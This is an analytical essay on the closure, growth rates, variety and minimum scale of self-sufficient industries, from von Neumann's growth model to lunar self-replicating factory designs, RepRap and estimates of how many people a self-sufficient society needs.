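Suppose the original economy makes 70 units of steel and 60 units of power a year. Production uses all of the power and 44 units of the steel, leaving 26 units of steel. If each unit of yearly output, whether steel or power, requires plant containing one unit of steel, the economy has 130 units of plant. If nothing wore out, the 26 spare units would enlarge the plant by 20% a year. If 10% of the plant wears out each year, replacing it takes 13 of the spare units, and the plant grows by 10% a year, doubling in a little over seven years. If 20% wears out, replacements take all 26 units and the plant doesn't grow. If 25% wears out, the plant shrinks, even though the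 economy still makes more steel than it uses in production.

That 10% is the economy's *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which an economy with given production methods can expand if it reinvests all its output. No other mix of the two products would allow faster growth, because a larger share of steel would leave the economy short of power, and a larger share of power would leave some of it unused.

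Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, solved the problem for any number of goods and production processes. (He had presented the paper at Princeton in 1932, well before his work on self-reproducing machines.) Let process *i* use an amount *a*ᵢⱼ of good *j* and produce an amount *b*ᵢⱼ of it, and let *x*ᵢ be the scale on which the process runs. The economy's greatest possible expansion factor is

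α = max over *x* of min over *j* of (Σ *b*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ)/(Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ)

where each sum runs over all the processes. For a given mix of processes, one calculates the ratio of output to input for every good, and the good with the lowest ratio sets the pace. The best mix is the one whose lowest ratio is highest. The growth rate is α − 1, so an economy with α = 1.1 can grow by 10% per period. Von Neumann expected α to be greater than 1, but he pointed out that his assumptions didn't guarantee it, since the available processes might simply be unproductive.

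His equations treat a machine at each stage of wear as a separate good, so a process takes in a new lathe and turns out a one-year-old lathe along with its other products. Binder's calculation accounts for wear by subtracting the goods needed for replacement each year. In the American figures he uses, most equipment depreciates by 10–20% a year and structures by 2–4%, so an economy full of short-lived machines has to replace far more than one made up mostly of buildings and pipelines. Leaving out wear would have doubled the calculated growth rate of the steel and power economy from 10% to 20%.

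Von Neumann also assumed that labour and natural resources could expand without limit. The threshold argument drops this assumption. If every process needs some good that no process makes, and nobody supplies more of it, then steady growth is impossible, however little of the good each process needs. Even if the good never wears out, its ratio of output to input cannot exceed 1, so α cannot exceed 1 either. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore the rate at which a system grows once it has achieved closure. Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year depends on robots and computers replacing human labour completely.

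### If people must still do one task in 20

Even if people must still handle one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones.

This is the multiplication formula with the workforce as *M* and 95% closure by labour. Dividing by 1 − 0.95 multiplies by 20. Because workers, unlike bearings in a warehouse, are available again the next day, they support a yearly output 20 times as large for as long as they keep working, rather than a fixed total.

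The formula uses hours of work, so "one task in 20" has to mean one hour in 20. If the remaining task took a fifth of the hours, output could grow only fivefold. The calculation also assumes that the capital for the automated tasks grows along with the labour supply, and that people leave other jobs to do the work that machines can't.

How much output can grow depends mostly on how easily workers whose tasks are automated can move to the tasks that still need people. Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers, of whom 50 already do the tasks that will resist automation. If the other 950 all join them, output can grow 20-fold. If only 95 of them have the skills and can get to the work, 145 people will be available to do it and output can grow 2.9-fold. If nobody moves, output can't grow at all, which is close to Jones's account of weak links.

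Wartime Germany offers some support for Binder. Galbraith recalls in American Heritage that after the great raids on Hamburg, workers from the city's banks, restaurants and shops became available to the shipyards and submarine pens. Workers can evidently change trades quickly in an emergency. But those people already lived near the shipyards, whereas Lee's remaining tasks are scattered across mines and plants around the world, and some may require years of training.

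Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings. Binder expects that by then, people will probably have worked out how to automate the final tasks. If the workforce stays the same size, each further doubling of production requires halving the human work per unit of output, so the human share must fall from 5% to 2.5%, then to 1.25%. To keep doubling every year, an economy would have to halve the remaining human share every year.

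The reply also holds only if people are available and willing to work. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI by a scenario in which every human has died. In that scenario *M* is zero, and 95% closure by labour cannot sustain production.

### Which thresholds are sharp?

As long as outside inputs keep arriving, closure has no sharp threshold below 100%. A system that is 99% closed can grow four times as large as one that is 96% closed on the same deliveries, and both can keep growing if deliveries increase. Growth depends on how large the outside supply is relative to the system and how fast that supply can expand. An AI-run industry that traded with people could therefore become very large without being fully closed.

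The need for a surplus creates a sharp boundary between growth and decline, but the growth rate changes smoothly across it. In the steel and power economy with 10% wear, raising the steel needed per unit of power from 0.5 to 0.7 units cuts growth from 10% a year to just under 1%. Growth stops at about 0.72 units, and beyond that the economy shrinks. This limit is well below the 0.93 units at which the economy would fail the Hawkins–Simon test, because wear uses up the surplus first. A system that had just crossed the boundary into growth would be self-sustaining but would take many decades to double.

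The threshold is sharpest if outside supply ends permanently. A system that makes every essential input can continue, but one that lacks a single input must eventually run down, even at 99.9% closure. It may have years to respond, though. If 10% of its capital wears out each year, about 35% remains after ten years without deliveries. If that is enough to build and run the missing plant, the system can still become closed.

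## Designs for self-replicating factories and what was built

In the 1980 NASA summer study, a team tried to design a "seed" factory that a rocket could land on the Moon and that would then supply all of its own materials, parts and energy. Freitas and Merkle contrast this goal of full closure with earlier space manufacturing studies, which assumed 90–96% closure at most. The goal did not necessarily include information, so people on Earth might still have controlled the factory.

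### A 100-tonne seed

The team considered two designs. In one, by Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, a "universal constructor" assembles complete duplicates of the factory. This design might have needed gigawatts of power, from tens of square kilometres of solar cells. In the other, by Freitas, a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across grows outward at its edge and starts with only 1.7 megawatts of power. The mass estimates below are for the second design and come from Freitas and Gilbreath.

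| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Help mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into floor slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul, grade and tow | 4.4 |
| Chemical plants | Turn soil into metals, ceramics and reagents | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | Cast and machine parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | Store parts, move them and fit them together | 2.1–3.2 |
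| Mobile repair robots | Install and mend equipment | 4 |
| Central computer | Coordinates the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Generates electricity | 22 |
| **Total** | | **63–146** |

The team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value, not as the sum of these masses. One reason was that four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much. The figure also lay between a 433-tonne seed that Freitas had proposed for an interstellar probe and estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves. The subsystem estimates are consistent with 100 tonnes, but Freitas and Gilbreath had good reason to call their numbers crude. The lower total leaves out the chip plant, whose mass is 3 tonnes in the same list and 7 tonnes in an appendix. Even 3 tonnes is over 20 times the lowest figure for the whole fabrication sector. With the plant included, the lower total would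 still be well under 100 tonnes.

The one-year replication time was also a trial value, and it refers to a working year. Each working year takes two calendar years in the study's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory on most of the Moon is in darkness half the time. Unpacking the seed takes another working year before copying begins.

If each factory then builds its own copy, there are 512 factories after ten working years, and together they make about 51,000 tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary give a figure of a million tonnes a year after ten years because they assume that factories cooperate on each copy and that every new machine starts helping as soon as it is finished. Output then multiplies by about 2.7 each working year instead of 2, which makes it 24 times as large after ten working years.

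### Matching the factory to the soil

The simplified lunar design needs only 18 elements because the team left out those the soil could not easily supply, including copper and the rare-earth metals. The factory would make wire by depositing aluminium as a thin sheet and cutting it with a laser, then insulate the wire with spun basalt. Iron would be the only magnetic material. A robot built there could have a motor in its elbow, but not the compact kind with copper windings and rare-earth magnets.

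To check whether there would be enough of each element, the team assumed that the factory processed 40 kg of soil for each kilogram of new factory, or 4,000 tonnes a year. This could yield up to 400 tonnes of iron, 280 tonnes of aluminium and 800 tonnes of silicon, far more than a 100-tonne copy could contain. It would yield only 4 kg of boron, but chips need so little that this would be enough for at least a tonne of them.

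Hydrogen was the tightest constraint. The soil would yield about 200 kg a year, and the factory needed hydrogen for water, ammonia and several acids. The team estimated that these uses would take 95% of the supply, leaving 5% for leaks and spills. Freitas and Gilbreath admit that a major leak could put the system at risk. The chemical plants could not run without hydrogen, even though a year's supply would weigh only 0.2% as much as the factory it helped to build.

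The team listed several possible solutions. The factory could process more soil, look for soil richer in hydrogen, use less hydrogen, take longer to copy itself, or import hydrogen from Earth as a vitamin. The problem now looks less serious than it did in 1980, because a factory near the ice since discovered at the lunar poles would not have to get its hydrogen from dry soil. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues point out in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016) that this ice contains large quantities of hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon.

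### Filling one gap can open another

In the team's procedure for reaching closure, designers start with a draft design and a list of 11 abilities. The factory must be able to assemble its machines, put together their subassemblies, make the parts, extract the materials and mine the minerals. It must also transport, inspect and store all of these, repair its equipment, control it and power it. The designers apply the qualitative, quantitative and throughput tests to each ability. Whenever the factory fails a test, they add a machine or change the design, then check again for new gaps. Once the design passes every check, they go through it again to remove unneeded capacity.

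Nobody applied the procedure to the whole factory, and the team found it cumbersome. The team came closest to a full application in the chemistry, where boron is an example of one requirement leading to another.

Chips need traces of very pure boron, which the factory purifies by first combining it with chlorine. The Moon's main source of chlorine is a rare phosphate mineral, and extracting the chlorine takes sulphuric acid. Making the acid takes a catalyst, and the usual ones contain platinum or vanadium, both rare in lunar soil. To avoid adding a platinum refinery to the list, the team proposed iron oxide or powdered ceramic, which also work as catalysts and which the factory could make. Extracting the chlorine also produces a mixture of acids, and one way to separate them uses calcium chloride as a drying agent. The factory can make calcium chloride from calcium and chlorine it already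 has, so this branch of the list ends there.

The team added items in this way until it found no more gaps. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or mineral types and 11 additional process chemicals. Some of the substitutes were poor. For example, chip making needs nitric acid, which industry usually makes using platinum. The team's substitute was to pass nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, which has a yield of 2.5% under ideal conditions.

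The evidence for parts closure is much weaker. A rigorous check would need a list of every screw, spring and washer in the seed, and Freitas and Gilbreath thought compiling and analysing one would take tens of thousands of working hours. The team instead assumed a typical part weighed 100 grams, which gave the seed about a million parts, in perhaps a thousand kinds. It chose four of the roughly 300 fabrication techniques in common use: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, drawing fibres from molten rock, and cutting and finishing with lasers.

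It then argued that these techniques could make the general kinds of parts found in ordinary machines, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes. Its list includes bushings, the plain sleeves in which a shaft turns, but not the ball bearings that others counted among the vitamin parts. Even if the techniques could make every kind of part, the casting robot would have to prepare a mould every 30 seconds for a year.

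In its plans for control, the team also left the hardest work to machines it had not designed. Freitas and Gilbreath expected the chemical plants to run on simple sensors and fixed routines, without cameras. But mobile robots would have to diagnose and repair burst pipes, jammed fixtures and damage from explosions. The team's alternatives were to have people supervise or operate the factory from Earth, or live inside it, but the factory would then lack information closure.

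### What the 90–96% estimates covered

The estimates of 90–96% closure come from three earlier studies: a 1979 report by Edward Bock for General Dynamics, a 1979 NASA contract study by Rene Miller and David Smith, and a 1980 article by the space settlement advocate Gerard O'Neill and two co-authors. Freitas and Gilbreath describe them as preliminary studies that concluded this much materials closure was attainable in "specific nonreplicating production applications".

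The 90–96% figures are projections for systems that nobody had built. A plant that could supply 96% of the mass of a solar array might supply much less of the equipment that makes solar arrays. The figures are therefore not the closure that a self-replicating factory has reached, or even the closure that the NASA team expected of its own design.

Other estimates from the space literature are lower. Freitas and Gilbreath expected no more than 60–90% materials closure from simpler lunar plants that extract only about six elements. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) discusses a factory with 80% closure, which means Earth must supply a fifth of each copy's mass. If that factory weighed 100 tonnes, each copy would need 20 tonnes from Earth, five times as much as at 96%.

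### Starting with machines that cannot copy themselves

Metzger and colleagues propose launching a small set of advanced machines that cannot copy themselves, rather than a complete self-replicating factory, partly because chip-making machines are so heavy. This set would build a cruder but larger second generation, and each later generation would make more of its own equipment. They compare the process to advancing from the machines of the 1700s to those of the 2000s in a few decades, with engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge.

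The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. The second generation is made from poor alloys, so its machines must be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. The model assumes that this extra weight is no longer needed by the fourth generation.

| Generation | Electronics made on the Moon | Main electronics imports | Control |
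|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Complete machines | Remote operators, or people at an outpost |
| 2 | Simple components at most | Boxes of electronics | Remote operators |
| 3 | 90% | Chips | Remote operators, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | 95% | Chips | Closely supervised robots, some remote operation |
| 5 | 99% | A small remainder | Loosely supervised robots |
| 6 | 100% | None | Nearly autonomous robots |

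The percentages in the table are targets that Metzger and colleagues put into their model, which calculates how quickly the industry would grow if it met them. The result is not evidence that robots could build a chip plant on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues expect that after a couple of decades of progress in robotics, robots will build lithography machines there as easily as people build them on Earth. The robots also depend on imports at first. From the third generation, the industry makes their structural parts on the Moon but still imports their motors, cameras, computers and sensors from Earth.

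Electronics make up about 5% of the mass of the first set. If a factory with the same proportions made everything except its electronics, it would be 95% closed by mass, within the old range of 90–96%. But the imports would grow with the factory. In the faster version of the model, rockets deliver 41 tonnes in total and the industry grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes. If 5% of that were electronics, importing them would mean launching about 2,000 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues therefore conclude that the industry must eventually make its own chips.

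In the slower version, rockets deliver 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the industry ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. It stays at around 100 tonnes for several generations, which the authors take as agreement with the NASA study about the size at which such an industry could take off. The agreement is weak evidence, because the NASA team chose its 100 tonnes partly to suit the rockets of the day. The authors also write that the NASA study did not attempt full closure, but according to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA team was aiming for full closure of materials, parts and energy.

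The growth results depend heavily on printer speed. The main case assumes 0.5 kg an hour per printer, but commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At that speed, each generation might have to work for as long as ten years to build the next, while machines failed and the wages of operators on Earth accumulated. The paper suggests printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which would be faster. Cutting the share of time with solar power from 70% to 40% also reduces net growth by more than a factor of ten. The paper describes the whole assessment as very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the robots from Earth.

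### Fewer materials, or a smaller job

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, tries to avoid the need for a chip plant. He proposes a lunar factory that makes motors, tools and structures from a short list of materials, mainly metal alloys, glass, ceramics and silicone plastics. He would use vacuum tubes instead of transistors for control, because a factory can make tubes from metal, glass and ceramic without the extreme purity and precision that chips require. But tubes are far larger than transistors and use much more power, so a given amount of computing needs a much bigger machine, which the factory must also copy.

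Ellery's design aims for nearly complete materials closure, but it would still import salt from Earth for the sodium and chlorine its chemistry needs. The factory would recycle the salt, so it would need little to keep running but more to expand. Ellery sees this as a safeguard, because people could limit the factory's growth by limiting its salt. His group has 3D-printed components for electric motors, which tests one important part of the design. It has not built a factory that makes those motors from lunar soil, or one that makes the printers.

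Designers can also claim full closure by giving the machines a smaller job. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes sending a seed, with a target mass of 8 tonnes, to turn an asteroid into the framework of a space station. Robots called spiders would make further equipment from the asteroid without direction from Earth. The goal is "full closure on the restructuring process", meaning that the robots can finish the framework using only the asteroid and the original seed.

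The seed doesn't need to copy itself. The robots would make tools more primitive than the ones from Earth, and they could not make some of the originals, including the Fresnel lenses that focus sunlight. In effect, the seed carries enough vitamin parts (those it cannot make itself) for one project. That could be a sensible way to build a space station, but the robots could not replace the lenses once they broke.

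### From shaken blocks to self-assembling robots

In the late 1950s, well before the NASA study, researchers built simple physical models that copied themselves in highly specialised surroundings, as Freitas and Zachary note. The geneticist Lionel Penrose, for example, made shaped blocks that hooked together when he shook them in a tray. If he added a pair that was already hooked, loose blocks that bumped into it joined up in the same way. The blocks copied an arrangement, but Penrose had to make every block and provide the energy.

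Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro proposed a series of harder tests, which Freitas and Gilbreath describe:

- **Phase A:** A robot builds a duplicate of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, then copies its program into the duplicate. The duplicate must then do the same, to show that it has inherited the ability.
- **Phase B:** The robot also assembles other useful products from supplied parts.
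- **Phase C:** The robot receives only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and must make all the parts itself.
- **Phase D:** The robot receives only soil, ores and minerals.

The NASA team expected Phase C to be much harder than the first two, because the robot would need machines to make its parts and would then have to make the parts of those machines too. Phase D adds mines, furnaces and chemical plants, which the system must also be able to build.

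Modular robots have done roughly what Phase A requires. In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated robots made of identical 10-centimetre cubes that could swivel and attach to each other with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes picked up more cubes from feeding points and assembled a second tower in about two and a half minutes.

This was an achievement in assembly. The robot had to lift each cube, line it up and release it in the right place, and the copy could work in turn. But the cubes arrived with their motors, magnets and electronics already inside, so the robot put together all the cubes in its copy without making any of the parts inside them. The experiment would have worked equally well if no machine could make a motor from ore, so it is very weak evidence that one can.

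Smaller modules would make the test harder, but the result would still depend on what the modules contained. A robot that built a copy of itself from thousands of screws, gears and coils would have to do much more than one that used four cubes, but it would still need someone else to draw the wire and cut the gears.

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the open-source RepRap project in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. By 2008, a RepRap had printed a set of parts for another RepRap, and people had assembled the second machine. Early models printed about half of their own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. The share would be lower if it included these fasteners, because a printer has many of them.

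The other half included the motors, electronics, metal rods and heated nozzle. People bought these parts, supplied the plastic and assembled the printer. RepRap therefore made some parts from prepared material, as Phase C requires, but did not do the self-assembly that Phase A requires. Some later designs replaced metal parts of the frame with printed plastic, which raised the printed share, but the printer still could not make a motor.

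RepRaps nevertheless spread to thousands of users within a few years. The parts a RepRap could not print were cheap and available from several firms, and hobbyists were willing to assemble the printers without pay. The number of RepRaps could therefore grow quickly at about 50% closure by part count, as long as people kept buying motors and building printers.

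## How varied and how large a self-sufficient industry must be

The owner of a RepRap 3D printer can buy its motors cheaply, but a system with no outside suppliers must make them itself, along with everything needed to make them. How much it has to build depends on *variety*, the number of different products and processes it needs, and on *scale*, the size of the smallest plant that can run each process at a tolerable cost. A well-equipped workshop may have the variety but make too little of everything, and a steelworks makes only steel despite its large scale.

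### The smallest set that can renew itself

Nobody knows the smallest set of industries that could reproduce itself, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that a search would find it. *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (Steel, Hordijk and Smith, 2012), a paper from research on the origin of life, studies a similar question in chemistry, which is when a set of reactions can sustain itself on freely available "food" molecules. The set must be able to build every ingredient from the food, and each reaction must have a catalyst that comes from the food or from another reaction in the set. In industry, ore and sunlight are the food, processes are the reactions, and machines are the catalysts, since a lathe takes part in a process without ending up in the product.

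Designers can easily find the largest self-sustaining set by listing every known process, striking out any that lacks an ingredient or a machine, and repeating the check until no more drop out. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method can guarantee an answer in a reasonable time once the list is long. Designers could instead remove one process at a time until they can't remove any more, which leaves an *irreducible* set. But there can be a vast number of irreducible sets, and which one they reach depends on what they remove first.

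For example, a system might be able to make its wire from either copper or aluminium. If designers remove copper first, they must keep the aluminium smelter and its large power supply. If they remove aluminium first, they must keep the copper mine and refinery. Neither design can lose another process and still work, but one may have far more processes than the other. NASA's closure procedure, which ends by trimming unneeded capacity, has the same weakness.

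*Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (2018) shows that the problem becomes manageable for a simplified class of networks, but industry doesn't look like an easy case, because most industrial processes use the products of other processes. The chemical model also leaves out quantities and wear, so it can help show how varied a self-sufficient industry must be, but not how large.

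### How one plant can set the size of the whole system

Variety and scale tend to occur in different parts of industry. The essay *Manufacturing and the US Economy* points out that there are relatively few raw materials, such as steel and plastic, and that giant plants make them because each material serves so many markets. Firms then turn these materials into a huge number of different parts, often in small workshops. A self-sufficient system needs both the giant plants and the workshops.

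A single industrial plant can be very large. Australia's main steelworks employs 16,000 people, makes about three million tonnes a year and takes half an hour to walk across (Handmer 2018, *How to Industrialize Mars*).

A hypothetical example shows how such a plant affects a small system. Suppose one essential plant weighs 1,000 tonnes and nobody can build a smaller one. Each year, the system's other machinery builds new equipment equal to 30% of its own mass, and a tenth of all equipment, including the plant, wears out.

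| Other machinery (tonnes) | Built each year | Worn out each year | Left for growth | Growth of other machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 75 | 125 | −50 | Shrinks |
| 500 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,100 | 1,900 | 19% |

With less than 500 tonnes of other machinery, the system runs down, even though it can make everything it contains. In general,

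minimum size = *d* × *P*/(*b* − *d*)

where *P* is the mass of the indivisible plant, *b* is the share of its own mass that the other machinery builds each year, and *d* is the share of everything that wears out. If the system needs ten such plants, *P* is 10,000 tonnes and the minimum rises to 5,000. Variety therefore adds to scale, because each new essential process may bring another plant that the system can't shrink.

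An industry that builds too slowly may never reach the size it needs, because its equipment wears out along the way. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) models the construction of a space settlement. If the builders installed 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year, they would finish in nine years without wear, or about 13 years with it. At 1,000 tonnes a year, wear would keep them from ever finishing.

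Making equipment locally also increases the system's electricity demand. In Turyshev's main case, 1,000 residents need about 1,800 tonnes of replacement and additional equipment a year, and making it on site raises average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts.

But "indivisible" often means only that a smaller plant would lose money. On Earth, a steelworks that spends twice as much per tonne as its rivals goes bankrupt, but a settlement with no other source of steel might accept that cost. A small, wasteful furnace could make the whole system smaller, so the minimum size depends partly on how much inefficiency the builders will tolerate.

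### 35,000 to one, and 24 days

Freitas and Merkle give a 35,000-to-one ratio for chip making, which compares the weight of a machine of several tons with that of the few ounces of chips inside it. The ratio makes chip making look infeasible for a small system, though they also calculate that the machine, at one chip a minute, would make its own mass in chips in 24 days, which seems quick.

At one chip per minute, the machine makes about 35,000 chips in 24 days, so the calculation assumes that each chip weighs a few ounces. If a chip weighs one gram, a 3.5-tonne machine must make 3.5 million chips to match its own mass, which takes more than six and a half years. But a copy of the machine needs only about 100 grams of chips, or 100 minutes' output, plus several tonnes of frames, pumps and other parts that a chip-making machine can't produce.

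The number of chips the system needs is a more useful measure. At one a minute, the machine makes about 525,000 a year. The hypothetical one-tonne digging robot contains 350 chips and sensors, so if the machine could make all of them, it could supply 1,500 robots a year. A 3.5-tonne machine is small compared with 1,500 tonnes of new robots, but it would outweigh the entire annual output of a system that builds three robots a year, even though the ratio is 35,000 to one in both cases.

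Both numbers also leave out the rest of the chip plant and its suppliers, which provide pure silicon, process gases and clean air. If that whole chain weighed 1,000 tonnes, a system with the growth and wear rates in the table would need at least 500 tonnes of other machinery to support it. A smaller system would do better to import its chips.

Freitas and Merkle think the ratio would matter much less for microscopic machines. They cite a proposed manipulator arm, which nobody has built, with about 50 parts and four million atoms. The arm would be only 50 times as heavy as its average part and, at its design speed of a million atoms a second, could assemble its own mass in about four seconds.

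### Copying the economy or simplifying it

One way to design a self-sufficient industry is to copy the existing economy and replace its workers with machines, as Binder assumes in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The great advantage of copying is that every process already works and every machine part already has a manufacturer. But the copy also needs every oversized plant and obscure supplier that the economy relies on.

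The alternative is to redesign the machines to need fewer inputs, as the lunar designs did. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory that makes steel, aluminium, plastic and propellant from local materials. Even with this short list, it may import more expensive equipment from Earth at first. It would also need astronauts to guide the work, and their number would have to grow nearly as fast as the factory.

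Each simplification costs something.

| Simplification | What the system can leave out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium windings instead of copper | Much of the copper mining and refining | Motors about 1.3 times as large and heavy |
| Ferrite magnets instead of rare-earth magnets | Rare-earth mines and separation plants | About a tenth of the magnetic energy for the same volume |
| General-purpose machine tools | Special dies and moulds for each part | More machine time per part |
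| Older kinds of chips | The most advanced chip-making equipment | More chips and electricity for the same computing |

General-purpose tools suit a small system. *Manufacturing and the US Economy* reports that a die or mould can take months to make and needs production runs of hundreds of thousands of parts to break even. A laser cutter and a bending machine can make many of the same parts without a die, though each part takes longer. Workshops that make small batches often use their equipment only 10–20% of the time because of slow setup and poor planning. Better software could raise this to nearly 100%, which might make up for much of the lost speed.

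Versatility alone is not enough to pass the throughput test. Handmer thinks a thousand people with the skills of Cody Reeder, who demonstrates mining and chemical purification on YouTube, could probably make anything on Mars, but could not make everything as fast as it broke.

Older chips are good enough to control a motor, but an AI running on them could need far more electricity. Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a server drawing about 12 kilowatts could do the thinking of over a hundred workers. That estimate depends on the computing power of a human brain, for which the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If older chips used 100 times as much electricity for the same calculations, the same work would take 1.2 megawatts. The system could avoid this by importing advanced chips for its AI and making simple ones for everything else.

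### A worked case: the magnets in a motor

If a robot's motors need heat-resistant magnets that are 3% dysprosium, each kilogram of magnets contains 30 grams of it. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, getting that dysprosium could mean mining and processing 50 to 100 times its mass in rare earths, or 1.5 to 3 kg per kilogram of magnets. That is a small amount by the standards of a steelworks, but variety is a bigger burden because the system needs a chemical plant that can separate a family of very similar elements.

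Ferrite, a ceramic made mostly of iron oxide, avoids all of this. But its energy product, a measure of how much magnetic energy a given volume of magnet can supply, is about a tenth of the rare-earth figure, so a direct replacement needs roughly ten times the volume. Ferrite is about two-thirds as dense, so the new magnets weigh roughly 6.5 times as much. A one-kilogram motor with 100 grams of rare-earth magnets would need about 650 grams of ferrite and a larger housing. Designers could reduce the added size and weight by rearranging the motor, or they could use a type without permanent magnets.

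If the change doubles the weight of every motor, and motors are 5% of the mass of all machinery, the total mass rises by 5%, and a system that took a year to copy itself would need about 18 more days. That seems a small delay in exchange for leaving out an industry. The weight penalty is much larger in a humanoid robot, where motors are a large share of the mass and a heavier elbow needs a stronger shoulder. A sensible design might use ferrite in pumps and conveyors, and save a small stock of rare-earth magnets for robot arms.

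### Counting products and parts

Published lists of products vary widely in length. Binder's American input-output table has 398 categories, which represent what he calls "millions of products", and his international comparison has only 45. The Harmonized System, which customs offices worldwide use to classify goods, has more than 5,000.

None of these is an estimate of the minimum variety. The lists include goods that machines don't need, such as cosmetics, so a self-sufficient industry could drop many categories. But each remaining category covers many products, so an economy could have a thriving electronics sector, and no gap in the table, and still lack a sensor that its steelworks can't run without.

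Parts counts are more concrete. A single car can have tens of thousands of parts, according to *Manufacturing and the US Economy*, and the NASA team assumed about a million for its lunar seed. But a parts count doesn't show how much equipment is needed to make the parts, since one casting process can make hundreds of kinds of part, while a single chip may take hundreds of steps.

Handmer uses a parts list to decide what a Mars settlement should make first. He sorts the parts of an open-source robot arm by mass divided by difficulty of manufacture, using cost as a proxy for difficulty. The structure comes first, followed by fasteners, bearings, motors and finally power and electronics. Making parts in this order would save the settlement a lot of freight early on and leave the hardest manufacturing problems for last, when solving them would save only a few more kilograms.

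### From ten people to a billion

Several authors have instead estimated how many people a self-sufficient society needs. This measures variety indirectly, since every trade needs people who know it. Their estimates range from ten to a billion, mostly because the authors counted different things.

The lowest figure, ten people, has little to do with industry. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) assumes this minimum because a colony must supply air, water and food, remove waste and handle disasters, and each of these five jobs takes two skills. Supply ships arrive from Earth every year and a half, and the simulation tests whether colonies of different starting sizes stay above the minimum or recover before the next ship.

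Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, removes the supply ships and arrives at 110. He lists the tasks needed to survive on Mars, estimates how many hours each would take a lone settler, and assumes that sharing and specialisation reduce the hours per person as the group grows. A group of *n* people can survive if

Σ *r*ᵢ/*n*^αᵢ < *C*

where *r*ᵢ is the time that task *i* would take one person living alone, αᵢ shows how strongly sharing reduces it, and *C* is each person's available working time. Metal production, for example, takes a lone settler 5,640 hours per Martian year. With α = 0.6, it takes only about 336 hours each in a group of 110.

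The figure of 110 settlers is less reliable than it seems. Salotti sets aside 41.7% of the settlers' time for sleep, meals and hygiene, and removes a quarter of the rest for children and others who can't work. That should leave about 44% for work, but he uses 31.25%, apparently because he took three-quarters of the 41.7% instead of the remaining 58.3%. With the hours in his published tables, the formula gives about 250 settlers at 31.25% and a little over 90 at 44%.

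The list of tasks matters even more than this arithmetic. Salotti assumes that the settlers can do without computers and robots but will make solar cells and spacesuits, which he admits will be difficult. His table lists metal production on a single line, however many alloys the settlers need. He therefore estimates the labour needed for a simplified way of life without checking whether the settlers could make every tool that life requires. He also cites Marin and Beluffi's minimum of 98 people, but that is the number needed to avoid inbreeding and survive accidents on a long space voyage.

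Estimates for modern technology are about a million times higher. The science fiction writer Charles Stross suggested between 100 million and one billion people in a 2010 post, which Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* excerpts. He thought civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Even a field with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, which also takes teachers. The economist Tyler Cowen, responding in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), guessed that living in a world of only one billion people, mostly from rich countries, would leave them about 15% poorer. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* describes an economy in which about 600 million people supply their own food and manufactured goods, as well as most of the world's information technology.

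Handmer reaches a similar figure by looking at which countries can make nearly all advanced technology themselves. He concludes that this takes hundreds of millions of people on Earth, and notes that Cuba, with 11 million, has tried hard to become self-sufficient and failed. But he also says that South Korea, with only 51 million people, has an essentially complete industry. South Korea trades heavily, though, so its factories don't show that 51 million people could manage alone.

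Handmer thinks that, with far more automation, a million people might be enough for self-sufficiency on Mars after 50 to 100 years of transport and building. He places the critical stage between about 1,000 and 100,000 people, when a city is too large to evacuate but too small to survive alone.

Erasmatazz's *The Economics of Colonization* proposes that 12 million people are needed to sustain the technology of 1830, because that was roughly the population of the United States at the time. This shows that 12 million people were enough, aside from some trade, but not that fewer would have failed.

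| Source | People | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* | 10 | Essential jobs in a colony with regular supplies from Earth |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Healthy reproduction over many generations |
| Salotti | 110 | Working hours for survival with simplified technology |
| Handmer, Mars | 1 million | Modern industry with much more automation |
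| Erasmatazz | 12 million | American technology of 1830 |
| Handmer, Earth | Hundreds of millions | Nearly all modern technology |
| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Present technology, including research and training |

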